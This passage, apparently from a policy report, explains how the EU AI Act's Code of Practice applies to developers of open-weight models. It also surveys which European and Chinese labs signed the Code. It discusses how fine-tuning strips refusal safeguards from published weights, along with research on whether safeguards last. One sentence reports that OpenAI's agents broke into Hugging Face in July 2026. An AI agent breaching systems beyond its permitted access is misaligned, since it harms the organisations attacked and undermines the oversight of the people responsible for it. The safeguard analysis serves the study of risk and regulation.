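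The broad reading can also count against a lab, because compute accumulates over the same lifecycle. This makes little difference for V3.2, since the extra 946 billion tokens took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, bringing the total to roughly 3.5 × 10^24. But if later versions took the combined total past 10^25 FLOP, a lab could not consistently treat them as one model for the deadline and as separate models for the compute count.

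## What does the Code of Practice ask of developers that publish weights?

The Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it and reduce the risks, but gives little detail on how. The Code supplies much of that detail. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while its safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Most commitments are worded the same for open and closed models, but several work differently once anyone can download the weights, and a few stop working.

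### The documentation form

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) combines the Act's two documentation duties in a single form. A company that has signed the Code must have all the information the form covers ready when it places a model on the market, though it may present it in another format. It must also update the documentation and keep old versions until ten years after the model's release.

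The form covers the model's design, training, data, energy use and licence, and shows who may see each item. The AI Office may request only the items that are strictly necessary, whether for itself or for national authorities.

The developer reports training compute to the AI Office to two significant figures, but to national authorities only as an order of magnitude. Companies building on the model receive neither the compute figure nor the number of training tokens, so a company planning a very large fine-tuning run can't tell from the standard documents whether it would become a provider. It can ask for more information, which a signatory normally has to supply within 14 days if the company needs it to understand the model or comply with the Act. But the signatory could refuse to disclose a trade secret.

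Evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash, is one of the requested items that are especially useful for published weights. A secure hash is a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. The authorities can use it to distinguish the developer's release from the modified copies that soon circulate alongside it.

None of this applies to a model that qualifies for the open-source exemption. The exemption is decided separately for each model, so Mistral needs no documentation form for Mistral Small 4 if that release meets all the conditions, but it needs one for Large 4.

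### Copyright commitments for open models

The copyright chapter has no such exception. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) requires signatories to put their copyright policy in a single document and make someone responsible for it. It encourages them to publish a summary but does not require it.

Most of the chapter is about web crawlers, which collect pages for training. A signatory's crawlers must not get around paywalls or other technical barriers, and must skip sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. They must also obey widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs, including robots.txt, a file in which a site owner lists what crawlers may not collect. The signatory must publish information about its crawlers and let rightsholders sign up for automatic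 notice of changes. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office, discussed this kind of transparency in July 2026, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

The Code's rules on web crawlers cover those that the signatory runs or has others run on its behalf. If a lab trains on a public dataset that someone else scraped, copyright law still applies, but the Code doesn't commit the lab to checking whether the scraper respected opt-outs.

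The commitment on infringing output is harder to meet with open weights. Signatories must use proportionate technical safeguards to stop a model from unlawfully reproducing protected training content. A company with a closed model can compare each answer with known texts and block close matches. This filter works only on the developer's own service, so the developer of an open model has to reduce memorisation during training, for example by removing duplicate documents.

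Signatories must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms. For models under free and open-source licences, they only have to alert users in the documentation that such uses are illegal. Communia (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, explains that developers couldn't add a contractual ban to these licences. This lighter requirement depends only on the licence, so it also covers an Apache-licensed model that can't use the Act's open-source exemption because it poses systemic risk. Mistral Large 4's licence probably isn't open source in the Act's sense, so Mistral would need to prohibit infringing uses in its terms.

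Finally, signatories must name a contact for rightsholders and deal with substantiated complaints within a reasonable time. A lab can respond to a complaint by changing its crawler or the next version of its model, but it can't remove a book from weights that people have already downloaded.

### Planning and testing for public weights

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for models with systemic risk. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the drafters say they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and ask the Commission to keep the duties limited to the most advanced models.

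**Commitment 1** is to write, follow and update a safety framework, a document that describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks. The company must review the framework at least every 12 months after release, and in that review it must consider how it expects to make its models available over the following year. A lab that plans to publish weights must therefore account for that in its framework, even if it currently offers only an API.

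**Commitment 2** is to identify the risks. Every signatory must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of many people or of important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other risks. The Code lists the release strategy and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the possible sources of risk, so signatories need to assess an open release itself.

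**Commitment 3** is to analyse each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could happen, and estimating how likely and severe it would be. The tests must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could. Misusers of a closed model can mostly just write prompts and use the features the company offers, but people with the weights can retrain the model, so a developer that publishes them has to test what the model can do after retraining.

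The same commitment covers monitoring after release. One suggested method is to log how people use the model while protecting their privacy, which a developer can do on its own service but not on other people's servers. Other suggested methods still work for open weights, such as collecting user feedback, paying people who report flaws, and checking public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of misuse. The developer may choose its methods, but they must be appropriate. If it also runs a chatbot on the model, it has to monitor the model there. Chatbot use may not be representative, since people who want to misuse an open model have good reason to run their own copy.

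### Outside evaluators

The Code requires a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one or the signatory searched early and could not find anyone suitable. A signatory that finds no one can still release the model, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The European Commission has promised to take into account that the market for such evaluators is still developing.

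After release, the signatory must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market. Publishing the weights is one permitted way to do this. It also lets evaluators see the model's full chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which companies often hide for closed models.

Publishing the weights fulfils only part of the commitment, because evaluators must also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one trained to be helpful but not to refuse dangerous requests. Labs would rarely want to publish that version, but they can instead give evaluators access through an API or on their own hardware. Signatories must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. With an open model, protection from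 retaliation matters more than access, because researchers can already run the model themselves but may still worry about being sued.

### Deciding whether to release

Under **Commitment 4**, a company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and may release a model only if the model meets them. For each of the four specified risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for mistakes in testing, for later improvements in the model's abilities, and for safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".

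If the risk is unacceptable, the Code requires the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. These measures do little about weights that are already public. A developer that publishes weights therefore needs a larger safety margin before release than one that can shut off access, especially because the Code also requires action when a risk is likely to become unacceptable soon.

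The Code lets each company choose its own criteria, which is a weakness. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers make judgements about what counts as safe and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose them as decisions. Signatories to the Code do have to justify their criteria to the AI Office, which answers part of the complaint. But two labs with similar models could both give the office well-argued reports and still reach opposite conclusions about publishing the weights.

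Commitment 5 is to use appropriate safeguards. These must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks, and the company must take its release strategy into account. A safeguard that is adequate for a model offered through an API may therefore be inadequate for one whose weights can be downloaded. The table applies that test to the main examples of safeguards that Samwald and colleagues give.

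| Safeguard | Effect once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Remains in every copy, though retraining can add the material back |
| Training the model to refuse | Remains at first, but others can remove it |
| Filtering and monitoring inputs and outputs | Works only where the host chooses to use it |
| Limiting access to vetted users | Ends for the published version |
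| Delaying publication of the weights | Useful until publication |
| Giving other companies safety tools | Helps with cooperative hosts, not with attackers |

### When the security commitment ends

**Commitment 6** requires cybersecurity for the weights and the hardware that holds them. The measures must protect at least against insiders and against a criminal team of about ten experienced people with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. The measures include encrypting the weights, recording where every copy is and limiting who can access them.

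The security measures apply to a model only "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted", since there is no need to steal weights that anyone can download. A lab that intends to publish its weights must still protect them until then. Anyone who stole them early would have a model that the lab had not finished testing and that might lack its refusal training. If the lab keeps a less protected version private, that version should also stay secure after the main release, because the Code of Practice treats versions separately where the context requires it.

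The wording doesn't specify who has to make the weights public, so under a literal reading the commitment would end even if thieves stole the model and posted it online. The company would still have to report the theft as a serious incident.

A second exception removes the whole commitment for any model, open or closed, whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one downloadable model. Each time a lab publishes the weights of a stronger model, other signatories may therefore be able to stop applying the Code's security measures to their weaker ones. The Code does not specify how to compare two models that are good at different things. A model might be worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro at most tasks but better at designing pathogens, and leaving its weights unprotected would defeat the commitment's purpose. The better reading is that the model has to be inferior in the abilities that matter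 for systemic risk.

### Reports, responsibilities and records

**Commitment 7** is to send the AI Office a detailed report on each model. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It also includes all the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards. For an open model, the figures without safeguards matter more.

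The developer must update its report if something materially undermines the reasoning in it. When the weights are published, other people's work may do this. If a hobbyist uploads a version with the refusals removed, or a new tool makes the model much better at hacking, the developer may have to reassess a model it can no longer change.

Publishing weights makes little difference to **Commitment 8**, which requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking its handling of risk. The person who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives a detailed legal interpretation and a checklist for dividing these roles. Smaller companies can give some roles to individuals where a large company would need a committee.

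**Commitment 9** requires developers to look for, investigate and report serious incidents. After an attack, the developer of a closed model can search its own logs. The developer of an open model often has no logs, so it relies more on the other sources the Code lists, such as police and media reports, research papers, and messages from companies that use or modify the model. It must tell these companies how to report incidents. Its own reports need only include what it knows, but it must record any gaps.

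**Commitment 10** requires the company to keep further records for the AI Office, including a description, as far as it knows, of how the model fits into finished AI systems. The company must also publish summaries of its framework and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The case for publishing is stronger with open weights, because the companies that host the model need to know which safeguards they must supply themselves.

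### "Similarly safe" models

The Code lets a company skip outside evaluation for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" on that risk compared with a reference model that has already been assessed. If this is true of all the risks, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to the model report.

The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have gone through the Code's full assessment, including a report to the AI Office. The company must also know enough about the model. The Code presumes that it does for its own models, and for others only if it has all the information a full assessment would require. Having someone else's weights is therefore not enough. A recent DeepSeek model would be hard to use as a reference unless DeepSeek had sent the AI Office a report and shared much more information than it publishes.

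The new model must then score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences. It must not introduce any new way to cause the harm, and it must have no known difference in design, safeguards or other characteristics that would materially increase the risk.

That last condition limits how an open developer can use its own closed models as reference models. Suppose a lab has assessed a closed model as safe partly because the lab filters requests and suspends abusive accounts. It then wants to publish the weights of a new model with matching benchmark scores. The new model is probably not similarly safe, because it lacks those safeguards. An open reference model would be a better comparison, because people could already have removed its safeguards too.

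If a reference model loses its status, for instance because researchers discover it is dangerous, the company has six months to find another or do the assessment it skipped. For a published model, that assessment would come too late to prevent the release.

A lab might instead argue that its model adds little risk because an equally capable one is already available for download. The Code lets the lab consider what other models on the market can do, but outside the security commitment, it still has to show that the risks from its own model are acceptable. This seems right, because otherwise each lab could justify its release by pointing to the previous one, and the least careful lab would set the standard for all of them.

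### A release from start to finish

Halden is a hypothetical European lab that has signed the whole Code. It plans to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold, and to release the weights under Apache 2.0 four weeks after opening an API.

| Date | What Halden does | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Settles its compute budget | – |
| 25 January | Notifies the Commission | Two weeks, under the Act |
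| 22 February | Approves its safety framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release |
| 1 March | Gives the AI Office the unredacted framework | Five business days after approval |
| 14 June | Opens a public call for outside evaluators | 20 business days is the Code's example |
| 19 July | Evaluators start testing | At least 20 business days is usually appropriate |
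| 6 September | Opens the API and submits its model report | By the time of release |
| 4 October | Publishes the weights | – |
| 15 November | Learns of a serious cyberattack involving the model | – |
| 20 November | Sends an initial incident report | Five days |
| 18 December | Sends an intermediate report | Every four weeks until the incident is resolved |
| 10 March 2028 | Sends a final report on an incident resolved on 10 January | 60 days after resolution |

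Halden needs its framework early because the four-week period starts at notification, not release. During training, it also has to run lighter tests at points chosen in advance. If it runs them after every 5 × 10^24 FLOP, it will test six times before the full assessment.

The API launch on 6 September places the model on the market, so the full assessment has to be complete by then. Halden's report should also cover the release of the weights. If Halden justified the launch by pointing to filters in the API, publishing the weights would undermine that justification, and Halden would probably have to repeat the assessment before 4 October. A lab in Mistral's position, which offers an API preview a few weeks before releasing the weights, has the same choice between one broad assessment and two narrower ones.

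A signatory acting in good faith can submit its full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay. For Halden that would mean 27 September, a week before the weights come out. But if it published the weights on the first day, the AI Office might not see the full test results until three weeks after recall had become impossible. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable, so the office would have some information. It would still be sensible to use the delay only for models that stay behind an API.

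On 15 November, a security company tells Halden that criminals used a retrained copy of its model to break into a shipping firm's network. Halden has five days to report the attack because it is a serious cybersecurity breach. It would have had two days if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, 10 if someone had died, and 15 if it had seriously harmed health, property or the environment. The deadline runs from when Halden learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved, so it might never have started if nobody had told Halden.

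The Act itself may not require a report in a case like this. The European Commission includes serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which might mean only attacks on the developer. The Code is clearer because it covers breaches that the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly. A lab that hasn't signed the Code could argue for the narrower reading of the Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) finds a similar uncertainty in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and concludes that it was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

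Halden's initial report describes the harm, the model's part in it and what Halden intends to do. The final report must also analyze the cause, including the inputs the attackers used and the safeguards that failed. Halden has no logs from the attackers' computers, so it will have to rely on the victim and the security company.

It is also unclear when Halden can call the incident resolved. Under the Code, it must first have taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. Halden can publish a safer version and help security companies recognise attacks that use the old one, but the criminals will still have their copy. If "resolved" meant that the risk had gone, Halden would have to send reports every four weeks indefinitely. The AI Office will presumably have to treat the incident as resolved once Halden has done what it reasonably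 can.

### What signing changes in law

When a company signs the Code, the AI Office focuses its supervision on the company's commitments under it, but signing gives no immunity. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page confirms that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, consider the Code adequate for demonstrating compliance. If the Commission fines a signatory, it may reduce the fine to reflect commitments the company carried out, but it is not required to. A company that signed the Code but ignored it would have no such commitments to cite.

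A company can also sign individual chapters. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

An open-weight lab that hasn't signed the Code might write in a gap analysis that it gives no evaluators special access because its weights are public. It would then need to explain how outsiders can examine the less restricted version it keeps private. The European Commission may send non-signatories extra requests, including requests for access to test their models and questions about modifications long after release. Requests for access are less of a burden when the weights are downloadable, since the AI Office can test the public version without asking.

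According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Code also informs how the Commission assesses the alternatives proposed by companies that don't sign it. These companies can use a different method, but in practice they will have to explain why it is as good as the Code's.

How much the Code helps a developer depends on which duties the developer has. If a lab's open models all qualify for the exemption, the Code helps only with its copyright policy, since it doesn't cover the training-content summary. Such a lab may also sign up to the safety commitments voluntarily, but it has little legal reason to until one of its models approaches the threshold.

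### Do safeguards survive publication?

The cheap attack on Llama 2 in 2023 showed that ordinary refusal training doesn't meet the Code's standard for published weights. The question is whether developers have since found anything more durable.

Some researchers have tried to train models so that their safeguards resist later fine-tuning, with disappointing results. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi and colleagues examined leading methods and found that small changes in how they ran the attacks could defeat safeguards that had seemed durable. They also showed that developers can easily overestimate their own defences. A lab's report that its safeguards survived one kind of attack shows little about whether they would survive others. This is a serious problem for the Code, which relies heavily on developers' tests of their own safeguards.

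Removing dangerous material from the data before training looks more promising. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of a fairly small model's pretraining data. The model resisted attempts to teach it that material for much longer than models with safeguards added after training, and its unrelated abilities did not noticeably suffer. But it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool.

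Filtering also suits some risks better than others. Detailed texts about pathogens are fairly distinct from other material, and most users never need them. The skills needed for a cyberattack overlap heavily with ordinary programming and security work, so a lab could not remove them without making the model much less useful. Filtering probably could not do much about manipulation or loss of control either, since these depend on general abilities such as persuasion and planning.

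A developer can instead assume that the safeguards will fail and ask whether the model would be acceptable without them. OpenAI did this before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al.) describes how OpenAI trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and compared it with other models. It remained weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3 and added only a little to what existing open models could do in biology. These results helped OpenAI decide to release gpt-oss.

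This approach fits the Code well because it tests what misusers could achieve, as the Code requires, and doesn't depend on anyone controlling the weights after release. But it works only if the tests suggest that the model would be safe enough without safeguards. If they don't, the lab needs either a safeguard that lasts or a reason to think that the harm is unlikely, and for cyberattacks in particular, it currently has no reliable way to provide a lasting safeguard. A signatory that took the safety margin seriously would then have to keep the weights private, at least until defenders had had time to use the model to find and fix the weaknesses it could exploit.

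## Which European open-weight developers signed the Code?

As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code. Eight are European companies that develop language models or image generators: Mistral, Pleias and LINAGORA from France, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Germany, and Domyn, Almawave and Fastweb from Italy. Most of the rest are American, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

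Several European open projects are not on the list of signatories, including the Swiss model Apertus and the Polish models Bielik and PLLuM. Their developers have still published training-content summaries, which independent researchers rate more highly than Mistral's.

### How the list changed

The Commission announced the first 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. According to Kroet's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, providers that already had a model on the market needed to sign before that date, while others could sign later. Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA did, and by 17 April 2026 the list had 28 names.

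By 1 August 2026, the day before the Commission could start imposing fines, the list of signatories had shrunk to 21. Eight small firms had gone: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta had been added, and none of the well-known model developers had left. The Commission gives no reason for the removals. The eight firms may have turned out not to be providers of general-purpose models, for whom the Code is meant, but Dweve and Open Hippo, two little-known companies from the original list, are still on it.

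### Mistral's position since 2025

Mistral lobbied against binding rules for models in 2023. On 3 July 2025, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined the heads of more than 40 other European companies, including Airbus and ASML, in an open letter asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years. The pause would have covered the rules for general-purpose models, due to apply a month later, as well as those for high-risk systems. The next day, the Commission ruled out any delay.

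When the Code came out on 10 July, it was still unclear which companies would sign (Kroet, 2025, *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code*). Mistral was among the first to commit. This was less of a reversal than it looks, because once the Commission had refused to delay the Act, Mistral would have the same legal duties whether it signed or not, and signatories could expect lenient treatment for a year. The Code also required little of Mistral at the time, since most of its new models had open licences and none was clearly above the systemic-risk threshold.

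Mensch has remained sceptical of the wider safety debate. In September 2026 he told CNBC that the American argument over AI safety had been a cover for his rivals' "negligence", and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). Six weeks later Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the pledge is weak. The promise means less for a company that publishes weights, because Mistral can shut down its own service but not the copies of Large 4 that other people are running.

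### Which of Mistral's models are open?

Mistral releases its smaller models under Apache 2.0 and tends to restrict the ones that earn it the most. Medium 3.0 and 3.1 are closed, and so are some of its speech models. Wikipedia's *Mistral AI* article lists one of these, Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2, as proprietary, though a model that only transcribes speech is probably not general-purpose.

The table shows which recent models have a public training-content summary. "Not found" means that no public copy has turned up, though Mistral may have published one somewhere obscure.

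| Model | Released | Weights and licence | Training-content summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 (3B, 8B and 14B) | December 2025 | Open, Apache 2.0 | Published, one for each size |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Open, Apache 2.0 | Published |
| Mistral Small 4 | March 2026 | Open, Apache 2.0 | Published |
| Devstral Small 2 | December 2025 | Open, Apache 2.0 | Not found |
| Devstral 2 | December 2025 | Downloadable, restricted | Not found |
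| Mistral Medium 3.0 and 3.1 | May and August 2025 | Closed | Not found |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | Downloadable, restricted | Not found |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Downloadable, restricted | Not found |

All five summaries are for models under Apache 2.0, although the duty to publish a summary applies equally to open and closed models. Similarly, Mistral offers technical documentation as a download for Large 3, which could be exempt from the documentation duties. In May 2026 its page for the Medium family, *Mistral Medium 3.0*, had no such download, although neither the closed versions nor Medium 3.5 seems to qualify for the exemption.

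This doesn't prove a breach. Mistral doesn't have to publish the documentation, and may be sending it to customers directly.

Some of the missing documents may also not be due yet. Mistral released Medium 3.0 in May 2025, before the cut-off date, and lists it as the only base model in its family. If Mistral made Medium 3.5 by training that base further, it has until August 2027 to comply for all three versions, under the Commission's reading of the Act. The same deadline might apply to Devstral 2. It has 123 billion parameters, the same number as Mistral Large 2 from 2024, so Mistral may have built it on the older model. The later deadline doesn't apply to Large 4, because Mistral trained it from scratch.

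Mistral's labels can be hard to reconcile with the Commission's view of what counts as one model. Mistral AI's *Leanstral* lists Small 4 as the base of the Leanstral models but classifies them as "Specialized" rather than general-purpose. On the Commission's view, Leanstral would legally be a version of Small 4, because Mistral developed it from that base. This makes little difference here, since Small 4 is open and has a summary. It would matter more if a company used the label to avoid the duties for a large closed model.

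### Mistral's training-content summaries

The summaries came late. In December 2025 the advocacy group Open Future complained, in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released models without meaningful summaries. Researchers who searched for one from Mistral in January 2026 found nothing. Mistral placed the three Ministral 3 models on the market on 2 December 2025, but the first version of its summary for the smallest one apparently dates from 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. (Mistral printed the date as 31 July 2025, which cannot be right, because the document gives the December release date.)

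Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that the company used more than 10 trillion tokens of text and between a million and a billion images. The company collected the last of the data in July 2025. Some of the text came from its own models, including Small 3.1 and Medium 3, and some from users of its other products who had not opted out.

Mistral is much vaguer about where the rest came from. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and it doesn't specify which edition. In the template's field for the names of the company's crawlers, Mistral writes "NA". Where it should list the most-used domains, it describes them as general-knowledge websites, academic and technical repositories, and government sites. On whether it has licensed data from rightsholders, it ticks "other" instead of "yes" or "no", and explains that it concludes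 "data access agreements".

Because the crawler names are missing, a newspaper that wants to keep Mistral out through its robots.txt file can only block all unknown crawlers, which may include some it wants to admit. The Code's copyright chapter also commits signatories to publishing information about their crawlers. Mistral refers readers to its documentation site for more, so it may provide some of this information there.

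Mistral AI says on a help page that it does not disclose its training datasets, to protect its intellectual property and the quality of its models. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the exact mixture of data, which the template doesn't ask for, but a weak one for withholding the names of large public datasets, which it does ask for.

Others have criticised Mistral on the same point. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, accused it of "open-washing" for publishing Large 3's weights but keeping the training data secret. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* scores the company zero on disclosing which of its services supply user data for training. Mistral's terms say that it may train on conversations from free, Pro and Student accounts unless customers opt out, but this did not meet the report's requirement to name the five largest sources.

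### Safety documents

As of early December 2026, no safety framework or model report from Mistral has been found. The Code requires these documents only for models with systemic risk, so Mistral doesn't owe them for most of its models. It classifies Large 3 simply as a "General Purpose AI Model".

Large 4 is probably above the threshold. If it is, Mistral needed a framework before releasing the model and had to send the AI Office a report on it by 6 October. Both documents are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Mistral sent them. The Code sometimes requires developers to publish summaries of these documents, and it seems to for Large 4. Mistral advertises the model as state of the art among open models for work that includes cybersecurity, and anyone can download it. Companies that host it would benefit from knowing how Mistral tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

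Mistral was also one of 16 companies that promised at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The promise was voluntary and separate from the AI Act, but it did require publication, so Mistral's lack of any public framework is harder to excuse.

It is also unclear whether Mistral has published its copyright policy, though the Code doesn't require it to.

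### How researchers graded the summaries

The most detailed independent assessment is *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. It divides the Commission's template into 242 questions, such as whether the developer gives a contact address. An evaluator scores each answer as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), giving more weight to important questions, and a second person checks the result.

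The scores produce two grades, one for transparency and one for usefulness. The transparency grade covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade covers whether people can find and understand it so that they can act on it, for instance by making a copyright claim.

AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026) gives the smallest Ministral 3 model 58% for transparency and 59% for usefulness, a C for both. The section on scraped data scored only about 40% on both measures, and the section on synthetic data scored zero for usefulness. The section on copyright opt-outs and illegal content received full marks for transparency, but this means only that Mistral describes its measures adequately, since the researchers can't see whether its crawlers obey robots.txt.

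Mistral's other four summaries also have a C for both transparency and usefulness. In December 2026, the table on the Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page showed a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness for most of OpenAI's summaries, and a C and a D+ for most of Anthropic's. Mistral is therefore about average for a large developer. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the Lab also credits Mistral with writing a separate summary for each model, whereas Google covers whole model families in one document. But Mistral's three Ministral summaries are largely identical.

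These grades don't measure legal compliance. The researchers count optional questions as mandatory, to reward developers who answer them, so a summary could meet the legal requirements and still lose marks. They also leave out questions that don't apply to a model, which favours developers with simple data sources. Bria AI, an Israeli company that trains its image generators on licensed pictures, has hardly anything to disclose about web scraping, so it can lose far fewer marks there than a company that scrapes the whole web. The comparison is still informative, because Mistral lost most of its marks by leaving out information that the template requests.

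### The other European developers

Companies marked "all" in the table have signed all three chapters, though the safety chapter applies to them only once they have a model with systemic risk. The grades are the Lab's as of 2 December 2026, and the transparency grade is listed first.

| Developer | Models | Chapters signed | Summaries published | Summaries not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph Alpha | Kolibri-1 | All | A+ / C+ | – |
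| Black Forest Labs | FLUX image generators | All | FLUX.3: B / C | Four FLUX.2 models |
| Pleias | Small language models | All | Baguettotron and Monad: A+ / A+; Pleias 1.0: A / A+ | – |
| LINAGORA, through OpenLLM France | Luciole | All | Base: A / A+; Instruct 1.1: A / B+ | – |
| Domyn | Domyn Large | All | B+ / B+ | – |
| Fastweb | FastwebMIIA | All | C / C+ | – |
| Almawave | Velvet | All | None | Three Velvet models |
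| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | None | Apertus: A / A+; v1.5: B+ / A+ | – |
| SpeakLeash | Bielik | None | v3 11B Instruct: B+ / C+ | – |
| Polish Ministry of Digital Affairs | PLLuM | None | 12B base: B+ / C+ | – |
| Hugging Face (France and US) | SmolLM3 | None | B+ / B+ | – |

Signing the Code is a poor guide to whether a developer publishes a good summary, because the duty to publish one comes from the Act and the Code doesn't cover it. All four non-signatories in the table have published a summary and have better grades than Mistral. Almawave signed in 2025, but the Lab has found no summary for any of the three Velvet models it thinks should have one.

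Black Forest Labs published a summary for FLUX.3, but the Lab could find none for the FLUX.2 models, some of which are downloadable and others available only through an API. As with Mistral, this may be partly because the summaries are hard to find. The Lab reports that it found some companies' summaries, including Mistral's, only by accident, on pages separate from the models.

Some small developers have gone further than the law requires. Pleias has the best grades for Baguettotron and Monad, which are probably too small to count as general-purpose models. Baguettotron has 321 million parameters, so it would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach the Commission's criterion of 10^23 FLOP. SpeakLeash, a Polish volunteer project, describes Bielik as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, so it probably isn't a provider and doesn't have to publish a training-data summary. It published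 one anyway and noted that the data includes Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian.

### Why Apertus's developers might not need the Code

The Swiss AI Initiative, led by the technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne, released Apertus in September 2025 under Apache 2.0. The Act covers Apertus only if the release counts as commercial activity, which is uncertain for a public research project.

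Signing the Code would do little for the Swiss team behind Apertus. The largest Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, is below the systemic-risk threshold, and its licence qualifies for the open-source exemption. The Code would therefore help only with the copyright policy, which the team can write without signing. The same is true of most small open developers, so their absence from the list of signatories shouldn't count against them.

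Blankvoort and colleagues contacted the four providers whose summaries they had graded, but only the Apertus team replied. It accepted their criticisms and planned to address them in its next summary. Apertus v1.5 nevertheless received a slightly lower grade than the original, and its transparency grade fell from an A to a B+.

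## Which Chinese open-weight developers signed or declined the Code?

No Chinese developer was on the European Commission's list of signatories on 9 September 2026. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax, Tencent, Baidu and StepFun were all missing, and there is no evidence that any Chinese developer has signed since. None of the eight is confirmed to have publicly refused to sign.

### Not signing is different from refusing

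In July 2025, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign because the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which draws on press reports, describes Meta as having declined to sign, but Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek only as not having signed. The European Commission sets no deadline for signing, so a company that hasn't signed may be opposed, undecided or not interested.

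Some reports of a Chinese boycott are about a different code, the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content. In August 2026 Huxiu published a commentary on the absence of Chinese model developers from that code. About 190 organisations had signed it, and Lenovo was the only Chinese company the commentary named among them. Meta signed the labelling code although it had refused the general-purpose Code, so a company's position on one is poor evidence of its position on the other.

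### What is on the public record

In the table, "unconfirmed" means that the company may or may not have the item.

| Developer | Signed the Code | Public statement on the AI Act | EU representative, copyright policy, training-content summary | Published safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | No | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Tests of its Qwen3Guard safety filters |
| DeepSeek | No | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed, apart from a brief description of training data | Safety report on R1 |
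| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | No | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Adversarial tests of Kimi K2 |
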